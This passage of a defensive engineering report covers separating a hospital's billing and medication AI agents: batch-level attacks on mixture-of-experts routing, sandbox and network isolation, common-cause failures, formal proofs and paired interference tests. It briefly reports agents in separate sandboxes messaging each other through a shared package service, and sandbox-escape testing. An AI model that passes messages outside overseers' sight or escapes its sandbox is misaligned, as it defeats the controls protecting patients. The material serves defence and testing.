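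*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes a toy experiment that showed this in Mixtral. The experiment added a cap of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens, and assumed that an attacker controlled the rest of the batch and its order. One of the eight short prompts in the batch asked for 1+1, and the other seven were chosen to fill an expert. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack failed when the cap was at least half the batch or when the order was random. Removing the cap eliminates the problem, and Mixtral normally has no cap.

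Rounding causes a more common batch effect, which happens without an attacker. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The fastest way to arrange a model's additions depends on the size of the batch, so a busy server may round differently from a quiet one. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

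Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect of batch size on a model's answers. The researchers sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

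Load on a shared model server can change the result of a calculation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%. We can't infer the medication agent's error rate from this, because its tasks are different and some of the changes may have corrected a wrong answer. It is still a good reason to calculate doses with ordinary code, which multiplies 20 kg by 15 mg per kilogram in the same way however busy the financial workflow is.

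The main open-source servers now offer batch-invariant routines, which give the same result whatever else is in the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional setting that works on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and SGLang has a similar mode. But *Vosti* (2026) found that both modes still gave slightly different internal results when the researchers varied batch sizes, cache reuse and the way the server divided up a prompt. The financial workflow's load could affect some of these conditions, for instance by pushing the medical workflow's text out of the cache.

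Keeping a model's results from changing with the batch now slows it down much less than it did at first. In Thinking Machines Lab's original test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement. Xin and colleagues found that each token took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as usual in SGLang's batch-invariant mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's, depending on the load. With their own system, Detent, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long when they tuned it for each load. *CoRun* (2026) reports that controlling the size and shape of each batch instead produces 15% to 324% more output than using batch-invariant routines.

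Making only the medical requests batch-invariant may not save much computing time. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request forced its whole batch onto slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. The hospital's one-way rule allows medical work to affect financial work, but a slowdown of that size would make the billing workflow expensive to run.

### OpenAI's redesign of its research systems

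According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages through a software package service that all of them could reach. The company announced a new design on 26 August 2026, in the plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The design allows for the possibility that an intruder or agent takes over any single task, service or machine. It has several parts:

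- High-risk or untrusted code from a model has to run in a virtual machine.
- Two independent sets of network controls limit what the code can reach. One is part of the sandbox, and the other is in the surrounding infrastructure.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the code can still contact, so that they don't offer a way around the other barriers.
- High-risk tasks get no route to the internet, including indirect routes through other systems. For specific needs, they can use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content.

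The second set of network controls matters if the first fails. A script that breaks out of the claims agent's virtual machine and takes control of the computer running it can switch off any network rules that computer enforces, but a firewall elsewhere can still block its connections to the medical servers. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop tasks and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

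Network controls can't prevent interference through the package service, because they have to let the code use it. The service itself must not store agents' files or forward their requests to other systems. The hospital could give finance and medicine separate copies of its package service and make both read-only for agents. A finance script then couldn't leave a file for a medical script or slow down its downloads.

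OpenAI had not finished all of these changes when it published the plan. The plan describes what the changes should achieve but gives no test results. The design is sensible, but there is not yet evidence of how well it works.

### The price of separate servers

The strongest argument for sharing is that agents leave much of their reserved capacity idle. A sandbox may need several processor cores for a few seconds, then almost none while the agent waits for the model. Li and colleagues found that sharing capacity with TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as reserving a fixed amount for each sandbox. The saving matters most when the model is cheap, because sandboxes then account for more of the cost. In their tests, processors and memory for sandboxes made up 16.4% of the cost of running an agent with GPT-6 Sol, but 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

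Those figures are for reserving capacity for each agent, but the hospital needs to reserve it only for each domain. Hundreds of claims tasks can share finance's machines, while medical tasks share a separate set. The hospital would get much of the saving this way, though the saving would be smaller for medicine if only a few medical agents run at a time.

Suppose the hospital owns four model servers that can each handle 250 requests a minute. It could add a fifth for medicine, which would raise the hardware cost by 25%, and medicine's 120 requests a minute would use about half of the new server's capacity. Or it could reserve one of the existing four for medicine. Finance would then have capacity for 750 requests a minute, and its batch of 9,500 would take 12.7 minutes, compared with 10.8 under the priority rule. Two extra minutes seems a small delay in exchange for keeping finance out of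 medicine's queue, cache and batches. Medicine's own requests could still affect one another, and both domains would still run the same model, with the same weaknesses.

Partitioning the shared servers costs less in hardware, but the hospital would need a priority queue to limit delays, salts to protect against disclosure and batch-invariant routines to keep answers from being altered. The two workflows' text would still compete for cache space, and the batch-invariant routines might cost more than the extra server the hospital avoided buying. Partitioning makes more sense for a small hospital that needs only one server, because a second would double its hardware cost.

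A hospital that buys model access from a provider can give each domain its own quota and cache by using separate accounts, without paying for a second machine. The main extra cost comes from processing any text common to both domains once for each. But the provider may still run both domains' requests on the same machines and in the same batches, unless the hospital pays for dedicated capacity.

Sharing servers lets prescriptions continue when a machine fails. If one of four shared machines fails, the other three can still handle 750 requests a minute, and the priority rule gives medicine its 120. With a single dedicated server, the hospital would need a backup to keep prescriptions from stopping. It could buy a spare or let the proxy send medical requests to finance's servers until the machine is repaired. Using finance's servers is cheaper, but the hospital would have to set up the priority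 rule and the salts on them in advance.

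## Failures with a common cause

Suppose the hospital gives its claims agent and its medication agent separate machines, contexts, credentials and model servers, but runs the same model on both. The hospital then installs a new version that tends to drop the last item from a long list. The claims agent starts leaving treatments off bills, and the medication agent starts leaving medicines off prescriptions. This design passes the noninterference test, because the medication agent would make the same mistakes if the claims agent had done nothing.

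Two workflows are isolated if neither affects the other, but they can still fail together if something else acts on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An overloaded shared service can cause one, and so can an update to software that both workflows have installed. Failures in isolated workflows therefore may not be statistically independent, because when one fails, the other may be more likely to fail too.

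### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a routine update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update was a configuration file with new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

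1. In February, a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the code that ran these rules supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests and the first rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it.
3. One of the July rules required a particular value there. The program that checked new rules also assumed 21 values, so it approved the file.
4. Falcon looked for the 21st value and read past the end of the list in memory.
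5. This part of Falcon ran in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer. An ordinary process with the same fault would normally have crashed alone.

More than 8 million Windows systems restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Staff had to repair each one by hand.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals by repeatedly scanning their internet-facing services. The scans detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) immediately after the update. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including health records, medical imaging and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days. The scans could not show what happened inside each hospital.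 A few of these services would probably have failed that day anyway, but coincidence can explain very little of the total, since one of the two types of scan found 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks.

The update also disrupted large US banks. The hospital and bank computers failed on the same day because they ran the same software, whether or not they were connected to each other. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

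Falcon was installed to protect these computers, and the hospital group's own safeguards could cause the same problem. If both domains use the same sandbox or proxy software, one bad update could stop billing and prescribing together.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each workflow fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both workflows fail on the same day with probability

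1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

or about once in 2,700 years.

Reliability engineers often describe dependence with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. If each workflow fails with probability p per day, then approximately

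P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If a tenth of failures share a cause, β is 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000, and the second is less than 1 in a million. The two workflows then fail together about once in 27 years, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Shared causes account for over 99% of these joint failures. Halving the failures with shared causes would therefore almost halve the joint failures, while fixing faults that affect only one workflow would hardly reduce them. Joint failures are too rare for the hospital to measure by waiting for them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. The hospital has to look for shared causes by listing what the two workflows have in common.

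### One model, one runtime and one update schedule

Two agents on one platform can fail together for many reasons. A bug in the runtime could stop both, and if they share an update schedule, both would receive the bug on the same night. An outage at the model provider would also cut both off from their model at the same time.

IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded 78 minutes of problems with Anthropic's service. Anthropic's status page reported elevated errors for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models. Running the two agents on different Claude models would therefore have given the hospital little protection.

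A second vendor would probably have helped that day, but vendors may share suppliers that their customers don't know about. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that all three services had problems on 3 September and that the providers identified no common cause. The overlap may have been chance. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had technical failures within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government saw no sign of a link. Walker (2026) also thought a connection unlikely in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. With so many large services, some will fail in the same week by coincidence.

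A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with than an outage, which is easy to notice. Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes.

### Do separately built systems make different mistakes?

One early proposal for safer software was to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions together and take the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

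In a million tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. The paper's statistics imply about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not hold for other programs and did not make the method useless.

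*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems, using many models and three programming languages, produced 48 working programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error, and changing the agent or the language did not prevent it.

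Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
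| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their departures from human ratings were correlated. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a hospital to find two excellent models with different weaknesses.

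Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured correlation depends on how researchers adjust for question difficulty and which models they include. These choices matter for explaining the errors, but the difficulty of a question doesn't reduce the harm to a patient who gets the wrong drug.

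*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often a second model fails when the first has failed, which Kim and colleagues' percentages don't show. It used retail and financial tasks, such as applying refund rules and checking transaction limits. Each arrangement had 6,000 tasks, and ordinary code scored the results.

| Second agent's model (the first always used Mistral Small) | Both failed | Expected if independent | Second failed when first failed |
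| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% |

Changing the model helped only a little, and changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. In this design the second agent received the first one's work, so some errors may have spread from the first to the second. Smaller tests in which the agents worked separately also showed strong dependence. The models were small and failed far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

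Choosing models carefully can slightly reduce the overlap in their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write and used this to pick groups of five. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

Adding more models soon stops helping. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent opinions that n reviewers are worth, when each pair's errors have correlation ρ:

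effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two.

### Different models, staggered updates and fallbacks

The hospital can give the two domains different models, update them at different times, or keep a way of working that needs no model.

| What goes wrong | Different vendors' models | Staggered updates | Fallback without a model |
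| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model provider has an outage | Helps, unless the vendors share a supplier | No help | Helps |
| A new model version makes mistakes | Helps | Helps if someone notices them in time | Helps once someone notices them |
| An update crashes the runtime or security software | No help | Helps | Helps if it doesn't need that software |
| Both models misunderstand the same kind of case | Little help | No help | Helps if its rules or staff handle the case correctly |

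Staggered updates are probably the cheapest of these. After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules to small groups of computers first, waiting before each wider release, and gave customers more control over when they receive the rules. The hospital could update the financial workflow a week before the medical one, but the claims agent never calculates a dose, so a model version that confuses milligrams with micrograms could run there all week without anyone noticing. The medical workflow therefore needs its own first stage, such as one ward where a pharmacist checks every prescription.

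The hospital should stagger changes to prompts, skills and tool rules as well as new software. Falcon's faulty code had been harmless from February until a new configuration file triggered the crash. Delaying an update is risky when it fixes a security flaw, though, because attackers may exploit the flaw before the medical workflow receives the update. For urgent fixes, the hospital could shorten the wait to a few hours, which is still long enough to catch an update that crashes computers straight away.

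A fallback covers the most kinds of failure, but it has to work without whatever has failed. A backup program on another Windows computer running Falcon would have crashed on 19 July too. For prescriptions, the hospital could keep a small program on a Linux machine that applies the dosing rule to the patient's weight and checks the result against the maximum dose, while a doctor chooses the drug. The hospital would also need recent printed medication lists in case the network fails.

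Staff have to practise using the fallback. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often underprepared to work without their usual systems, and that doing so is associated with more medical errors. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an average of more than 24 days on fallback procedures when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to use them. The medical workflow's fallback should come first, since most bills can wait a few days. The financial workflow needs one too, because a long interruption to billing eventually affects care, as the loss of Change Healthcare showed.

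### When a second model adds errors

If the hospital already uses the best model it can get, any second model will be weaker, and may add more errors than its diversity removes. Good evidence supports this objection when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reports that combining several answers from one strong model scored 65.7 on a test of answer quality, compared with 59.1 for a mixture of models. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) reports that mixed groups usually scored between their best and worst members, and that asking one model the same question in several wordings worked better.

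Voting does protect against a bad model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on extracting hazard statements from official pages about chemicals. On substances with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. Their majority vote failed once in 70. The test covered only nine substances, too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable. The paper also notes that the vote-counting software is a single point of failure.

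Ron and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. But one very poor program accounted for 218 of the 387, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which system is best.

The hospital can still benefit from a weaker model if that model never overrides the better one. The simplest way is to keep the best model for medicine and use another vendor's for finance. Suppose finance then fails on two days in 1,000 instead of one, but the share of medicine's failures that also affect finance drops from 10% to 2%. Both would fail together about once in 46,000 days instead of once in 10,000. Finance would fail more often, but staff can usually correct a wrong bill. The weaker model could also stand in for medicine's main model during an outage, if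 it performs better than the manual fallback.

A weaker model can also act as a check. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. The hospital could hold any prescription on which two models disagree until a pharmacist has reviewed it. Suppose the main model gets 2 of 200 daily prescriptions wrong and the weaker one gets 10 wrong, including one on which both make the same mistake. The pharmacist would review ten prescriptions a day and could catch one of the main model's two errors. Both models would agree on the other error, so it would reach the patient unless a dose limit or a person caught it.

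## How to show that the separation holds

A diagram with a barrier at every point where finance could affect medicine shows only what the hospital group's engineers intended. Companies that build aircraft, medical devices and payment systems have had to show regulators and customers for years that such barriers work, so the rules they follow are a good place to start.

### What other industries require

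Aircraft once kept their automated functions apart by giving each one its own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes how the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management exchanged little besides sensor and control data, so a fault usually stayed in the computer where it began. Newer aircraft run several functions on one computer and have to recreate that containment in software, which engineers call partitioning. Rushby's standard is that a shared computer should contain faults just as effectively as separate processors joined by dedicated wires. The standard covers timing as well as memory, because a program can affect another by delaying its turn on the processor, even without touching its data. In a related NASA report, DiVito (1998) used methods from computer security to write a mathematical model of partitioning and tried it on three candidate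 designs.

ARINC 653 is a standard interface between aircraft applications and a partitioned operating system. Each partition has its own memory and fixed slots in a repeating schedule. According to a passage in ARINC 653 quoted by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, compliance should not be treated as assurance of robust partitioning. The supplier needs further evidence for the particular aircraft. Similarly, a hospital that buys a certified sandbox needs further evidence, because the certificate doesn't cover the folders and network routes that its staff later open.

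IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, classifies software by the harm that a failure could cause. Class C, the highest, covers possible death or serious injury. Each part of a system inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer justifies a lower one in writing, including what segregates that part from the rest. For class C software, the manufacturer must also state how it ensures that the segregation works. The standard's example is separate processors that share no resources. Whether a medication agent counts as a medical device depends on the country and the intended use. If the hospital's whole platform counted as one and its software was class C, the claims agent would be class C too until somebody justified a lower class for it. That default seems right for agents because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says the barrier works.

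PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, lets companies that handle card numbers choose whether to separate their card systems from the rest of their network. Doing so can free the other systems from most of the rules, but testers must then try to get through all the controls that separate the two. They must do this at least once a year, or every six months at companies that provide services to others, and after any change to those controls. The tester can be an employee but must be independent of the staff who run the systems.

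The legal rule closest to the hospital's problem is in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If a claims clearinghouse is part of a larger organisation, it must have policies and procedures that protect its electronic patient data from unauthorised access by the rest of the organisation. A hospital that only bills for its own patients is not a clearinghouse, so the rule does not apply to it. The rule also protects the clearinghouse's data rather than anybody's prescriptions. HIPAA requires periodic security evaluations too, but does not specify how often to do them or which tests to use.

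In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule that would require network segmentation, vulnerability scans at least every six months and penetration tests, in which testers attack the system, at least once a year. The rule is still a proposal. The department had projected a final rule for May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that projected dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule stays in force. The HIPAA changes that the department published on 19 November 2026 are to the separate Privacy Rule, as Hellman (2026) explains in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*.

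The EHR Association (2026), in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, objects that some of the proposal's technical requirements refer to outside standards without naming them. Any test of isolation has to avoid this problem by defining what counts as a pass, because otherwise a hospital cannot show that it has passed.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence than any of these regimes demands. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented in *seL4* what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose kernel's actual code controls the flow of information. The seL4 kernel divides a computer into partitions, and its administrator decides which partitions may affect which others.

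The property that Murray and colleagues proved compares two runs of a system. For example, two copies of a computer might each have a finance partition and a medical partition, where finance may not affect medicine. Everything that may affect medicine is identical in both copies, but finance's memory contains different invoices. After any number of steps, the medical partition must have the same contents in both. The standard definition of noninterference instead compares a run with one in which finance's actions are deleted. Murray and colleagues chose to vary the data because seL4 gives partitions turns on a fixed schedule, so the medical partition's contents may depend on finance having had a turn, but not on what finance did during it.

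The proof has four main parts:

1. It reduces the claim about all possible runs to a claim about one step. After any step, a partition's contents may depend only on its own earlier contents, the scheduler's, and those of the partition that was running, if the policy allows that partition to affect it.
2. If the running partition may not affect medicine, an earlier theorem shows that the step changes nothing in medicine.
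3. If it may, the kernel must not reveal anything beyond what the policy permits. This part took most of the work.
4. These results apply to a specification of the kernel. An earlier proof shows that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code do only what the specification allows, so the results hold for the code too.

The project took about 51 person-months, and the earlier proof in step 4 had taken 25 person-years. Through the project, Murray and colleagues found channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. One example, which few testers would have thought to look for, involves how the kernel deletes objects. It deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that deletes its own reference could find out whether another partition still has one. The remedy is to keep a spare reference that no partition can delete.

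The proof assumes that the administrator has set up the partitions correctly, disabled all interrupts except the timer, and stopped devices from writing directly to memory. It also assumes that the hardware, the start-up code, the compiler and 450 lines of low-level code work as expected. Later work has removed some of these assumptions on some processors. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a proof of correct compilation for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, and *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm. But Heiser (2026) notes that the verification still applies only when seL4 uses a single processor core.

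Those conditions rule out the hospital's model server, which uses many cores and graphics processors that read and write memory directly. The gateway is a better candidate because it is a small program that checks a few fields and could run in its own partition.

The proof does not cover timing, so the cache channels that Ge and colleagues measured remain possible. A partition can also overrun its turn by making a system call just before the turn ends. The seL4 Foundation states that timing channels "must be dealt with empirically", which means by measurement. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) still listed formal verification of the new protections among the next steps.

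The proof doesn't cover a model's choices either. It treats everything inside a partition as a potentially malicious program and shows only that the program cannot get around the kernel's policy. The medication agent could read a genuine insurance denial from a permitted channel and drop a blood thinner in response, even though the kernel enforced its policy correctly.

The hospital also can't apply the same property directly to an agent's outputs, because most agents vary their outputs by design. Murray and colleagues had to remove all unexplained variation from the behaviour that programs could observe, since a choice that looks arbitrary might depend on another partition's data. The hospital can still compare two runs that differ only in what finance does.

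### A paired test for the two agents

The test needs a copy of the platform with invented patients and the same software versions and settings as the live one. One pair of runs could go like this:

1. The testers restore a saved starting state and ask the medication agent to prepare a painkiller prescription for a child who weighs 20 kg. Finance does nothing. They record the prescription and how long it took.
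2. They restore the same state and give the medication agent exactly the same inputs. This time finance is active. It might run a month-end batch, try to write 44 into every weight field it can reach, or process a letter with a hidden instruction.
3. They compare the drug, dose, frequency, duration and recipient, and check that the second prescription also arrived within the time limit.

They then repeat this with other patients and other financial activity. Messages that finance is allowed to send through the gateway, such as an insurer's approval, count as medical inputs and stay the same in both runs. Otherwise the test would report permitted effects as failures.

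The testers should also check that the test can fail. They can restore finance's access to the shared weight field, and the test should then report a dose of 660 mg instead of 300 mg. If it still reports 300 mg, it is probably not exercising the path they think it is.

### Allowing for random outputs

Much of the random variation between runs disappears if the testers compare only the fields that determine treatment. They can treat "take with food" and "take at mealtimes" as the same instruction, but they must treat 300 mg and 330 mg as different doses. If the hospital runs its own model server, it can also make the model always choose the most likely token and use batch-invariant routines. Two runs with the same medical inputs should then match almost exactly, so even small effects will be easy to see. The testers still need runs with the live settings, because an effect might appear only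 under those settings.

Where choices remain random, the testers have to compare how often each outcome occurs with finance idle and with finance active. If finance's activity raised the share of prescriptions referred to a pharmacist from 1% to 10%, 300 runs of each kind would yield about 3 referrals with finance idle and 30 with it active, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If the share rose only to 2%, the counts would be about 3 and 6, which could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,300 runs of each kind. It also helps to compare one set of idle runs with another to measure the normal variation.

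### What 300 clean runs show

Some outputs should never differ, such as a dose that ordinary code calculates from the patient's weight. For these, the testers can simply count the pairs that don't match. Suppose they run 300 independent pairs and every one matches. If finance changed the dose in a share p of cases, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 0.01, the probability of 300 matches is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. A higher rate would make 300 matches even less likely, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test cannot show that. In general, n clean runs give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

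| Pairs, all matching | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | What that limit would mean at 200 prescriptions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 altered doses a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 50 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 14 years |

Two altered doses a day would be intolerable, so 300 clean pairs are weak evidence for medication. If each pair takes two minutes, one test platform would need about six weeks to run 30,000 pairs and more than 11 years to run three million. A hospital group could manage 30,000 by running several copies of the platform. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever somebody changes the model, a prompt or a tool rule, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

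The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work. Three hundred runs with the same child and slightly different invoices provide little evidence that the separation holds for adults with kidney disease. If the financial workflow delays prescriptions only during the month-end batch, a test without that batch will miss the problem, however many pairs it has.

The limit is even less meaningful against attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one insurer's letter in a million has wording that gets past every check, random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. Repetition alone can also work. If each letter has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance of at least one success.

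To prevent alteration, the hospital should therefore rely mainly on barriers that work for every input. Finance's restricted database account is one such barrier, and a reviewer can check its permissions directly. Paired tests are most useful for finding routes the reviewer didn't know about and for measuring delays, which permissions don't control.

### The lack of shared benchmarks

Published research gives the hospital little help in choosing between designs. In July 2026, Rashidi found a gap between research on isolation and research on access control, and it extends to all five isolation papers and all six access-control papers. Each paper reported results against its own choice of attacks, and none used a shared benchmark to compare the two approaches. The hospital therefore can't tell whether IsolateGPT's separate contexts would stop more attacks than PORTICO's expiring permissions,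 or how much better the two would work together.

Existing tests could fill this gap. SandboxEscapeBench puts known weaknesses into containers and measures whether a model can break out. RedCode has more than 4,000 cases that test whether agents will write or run risky code. Rashidi found that nobody had used either to compare isolation with access control. Nor had the papers on either kind of defence tested it against the bypasses that Chen and Lin's ShellSieve found in real command lists, although those would serve as a ready-made set of attacks.

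Researchers who choose their own attacks may overlook the ones their design handles badly. Outsiders with a reason to succeed test a design better. Rashidi describes a hacking contest, Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, that offered prizes for breaking into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding agent Cursor. Entrants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and persuading the model to produce forbidden text didn't count. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. The contest is good evidence that professionally maintained agents still have exploitable flaws, but its results can't be used to rank the products because each entrant chose which one to attack.

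The hospital could compare the designs it is considering by running the same paired tests, with the same model and attacks, on each one separately and on all of them together. It should also pay an outside team to attack the designs it shortlists. The results would apply only to the hospital's own tasks, which are the ones it has to decide about.

### Checking the settings that are actually in use

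This evidence only describes the system during the test, and one wrong setting can make it irrelevant. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had left supposedly closed tests connected to the internet without anyone noticing. Its follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), recommends verifying the configuration before every such test. A hospital platform runs all day, so it needs continuous checks.

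These checks start from a written list of what should be true. For example, the claims sandbox can reach only the insurers' addresses and the gateway, finance's database account cannot write prescriptions, and the two domains use different model keys. A small program then does two things every few minutes and after every change:

1. It asks the firewall, the database and the other systems for the settings they are using now, and compares them with the list. Reading the configuration files is not enough, because somebody may have changed a live system without updating its file.
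2. It tries forbidden actions from inside the claims sandbox, such as connecting to the medical database or changing an invented patient's prescription. These should all fail. It also tries a permitted action, which should succeed. If both kinds fail, the program itself may have lost its connection, and the refusals prove nothing.

Both checks are necessary because comparing settings can miss a route that nobody listed, such as an old network link, and trial actions cover only the routes that somebody thought to try. Frequent checks also find mistakes sooner. If an engineer opens a firewall port for a data transfer and forgets to close it, a check that runs every five minutes would find it within five minutes, but an annual penetration test could miss it for most of a year.

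Anthropic also recommends telling the model, before tests begin, to try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The hospital could do this on its test platform whenever it installs a new model, since a stronger model may find a way out that the previous one missed.

Searching the logs afterwards is useful only as a backup, because it can miss evidence and happens too late to stop a patient from taking the wrong dose. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

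The checking program needs limits because it has access to both domains. It should use only invented patients and report only whether each check passed, so that it cannot carry a diagnosis into finance. The hospital must also decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If the claims sandbox can reach the medical database, the program can pause the claims agent immediately and alert an engineer, since most bills can wait. It should not stop the medication agent automatically, because a false alarm would then delay every discharge. A pharmacist can check each prescription by hand until the engineer has closed the route and confirmed that finance changed nothing while it was open.
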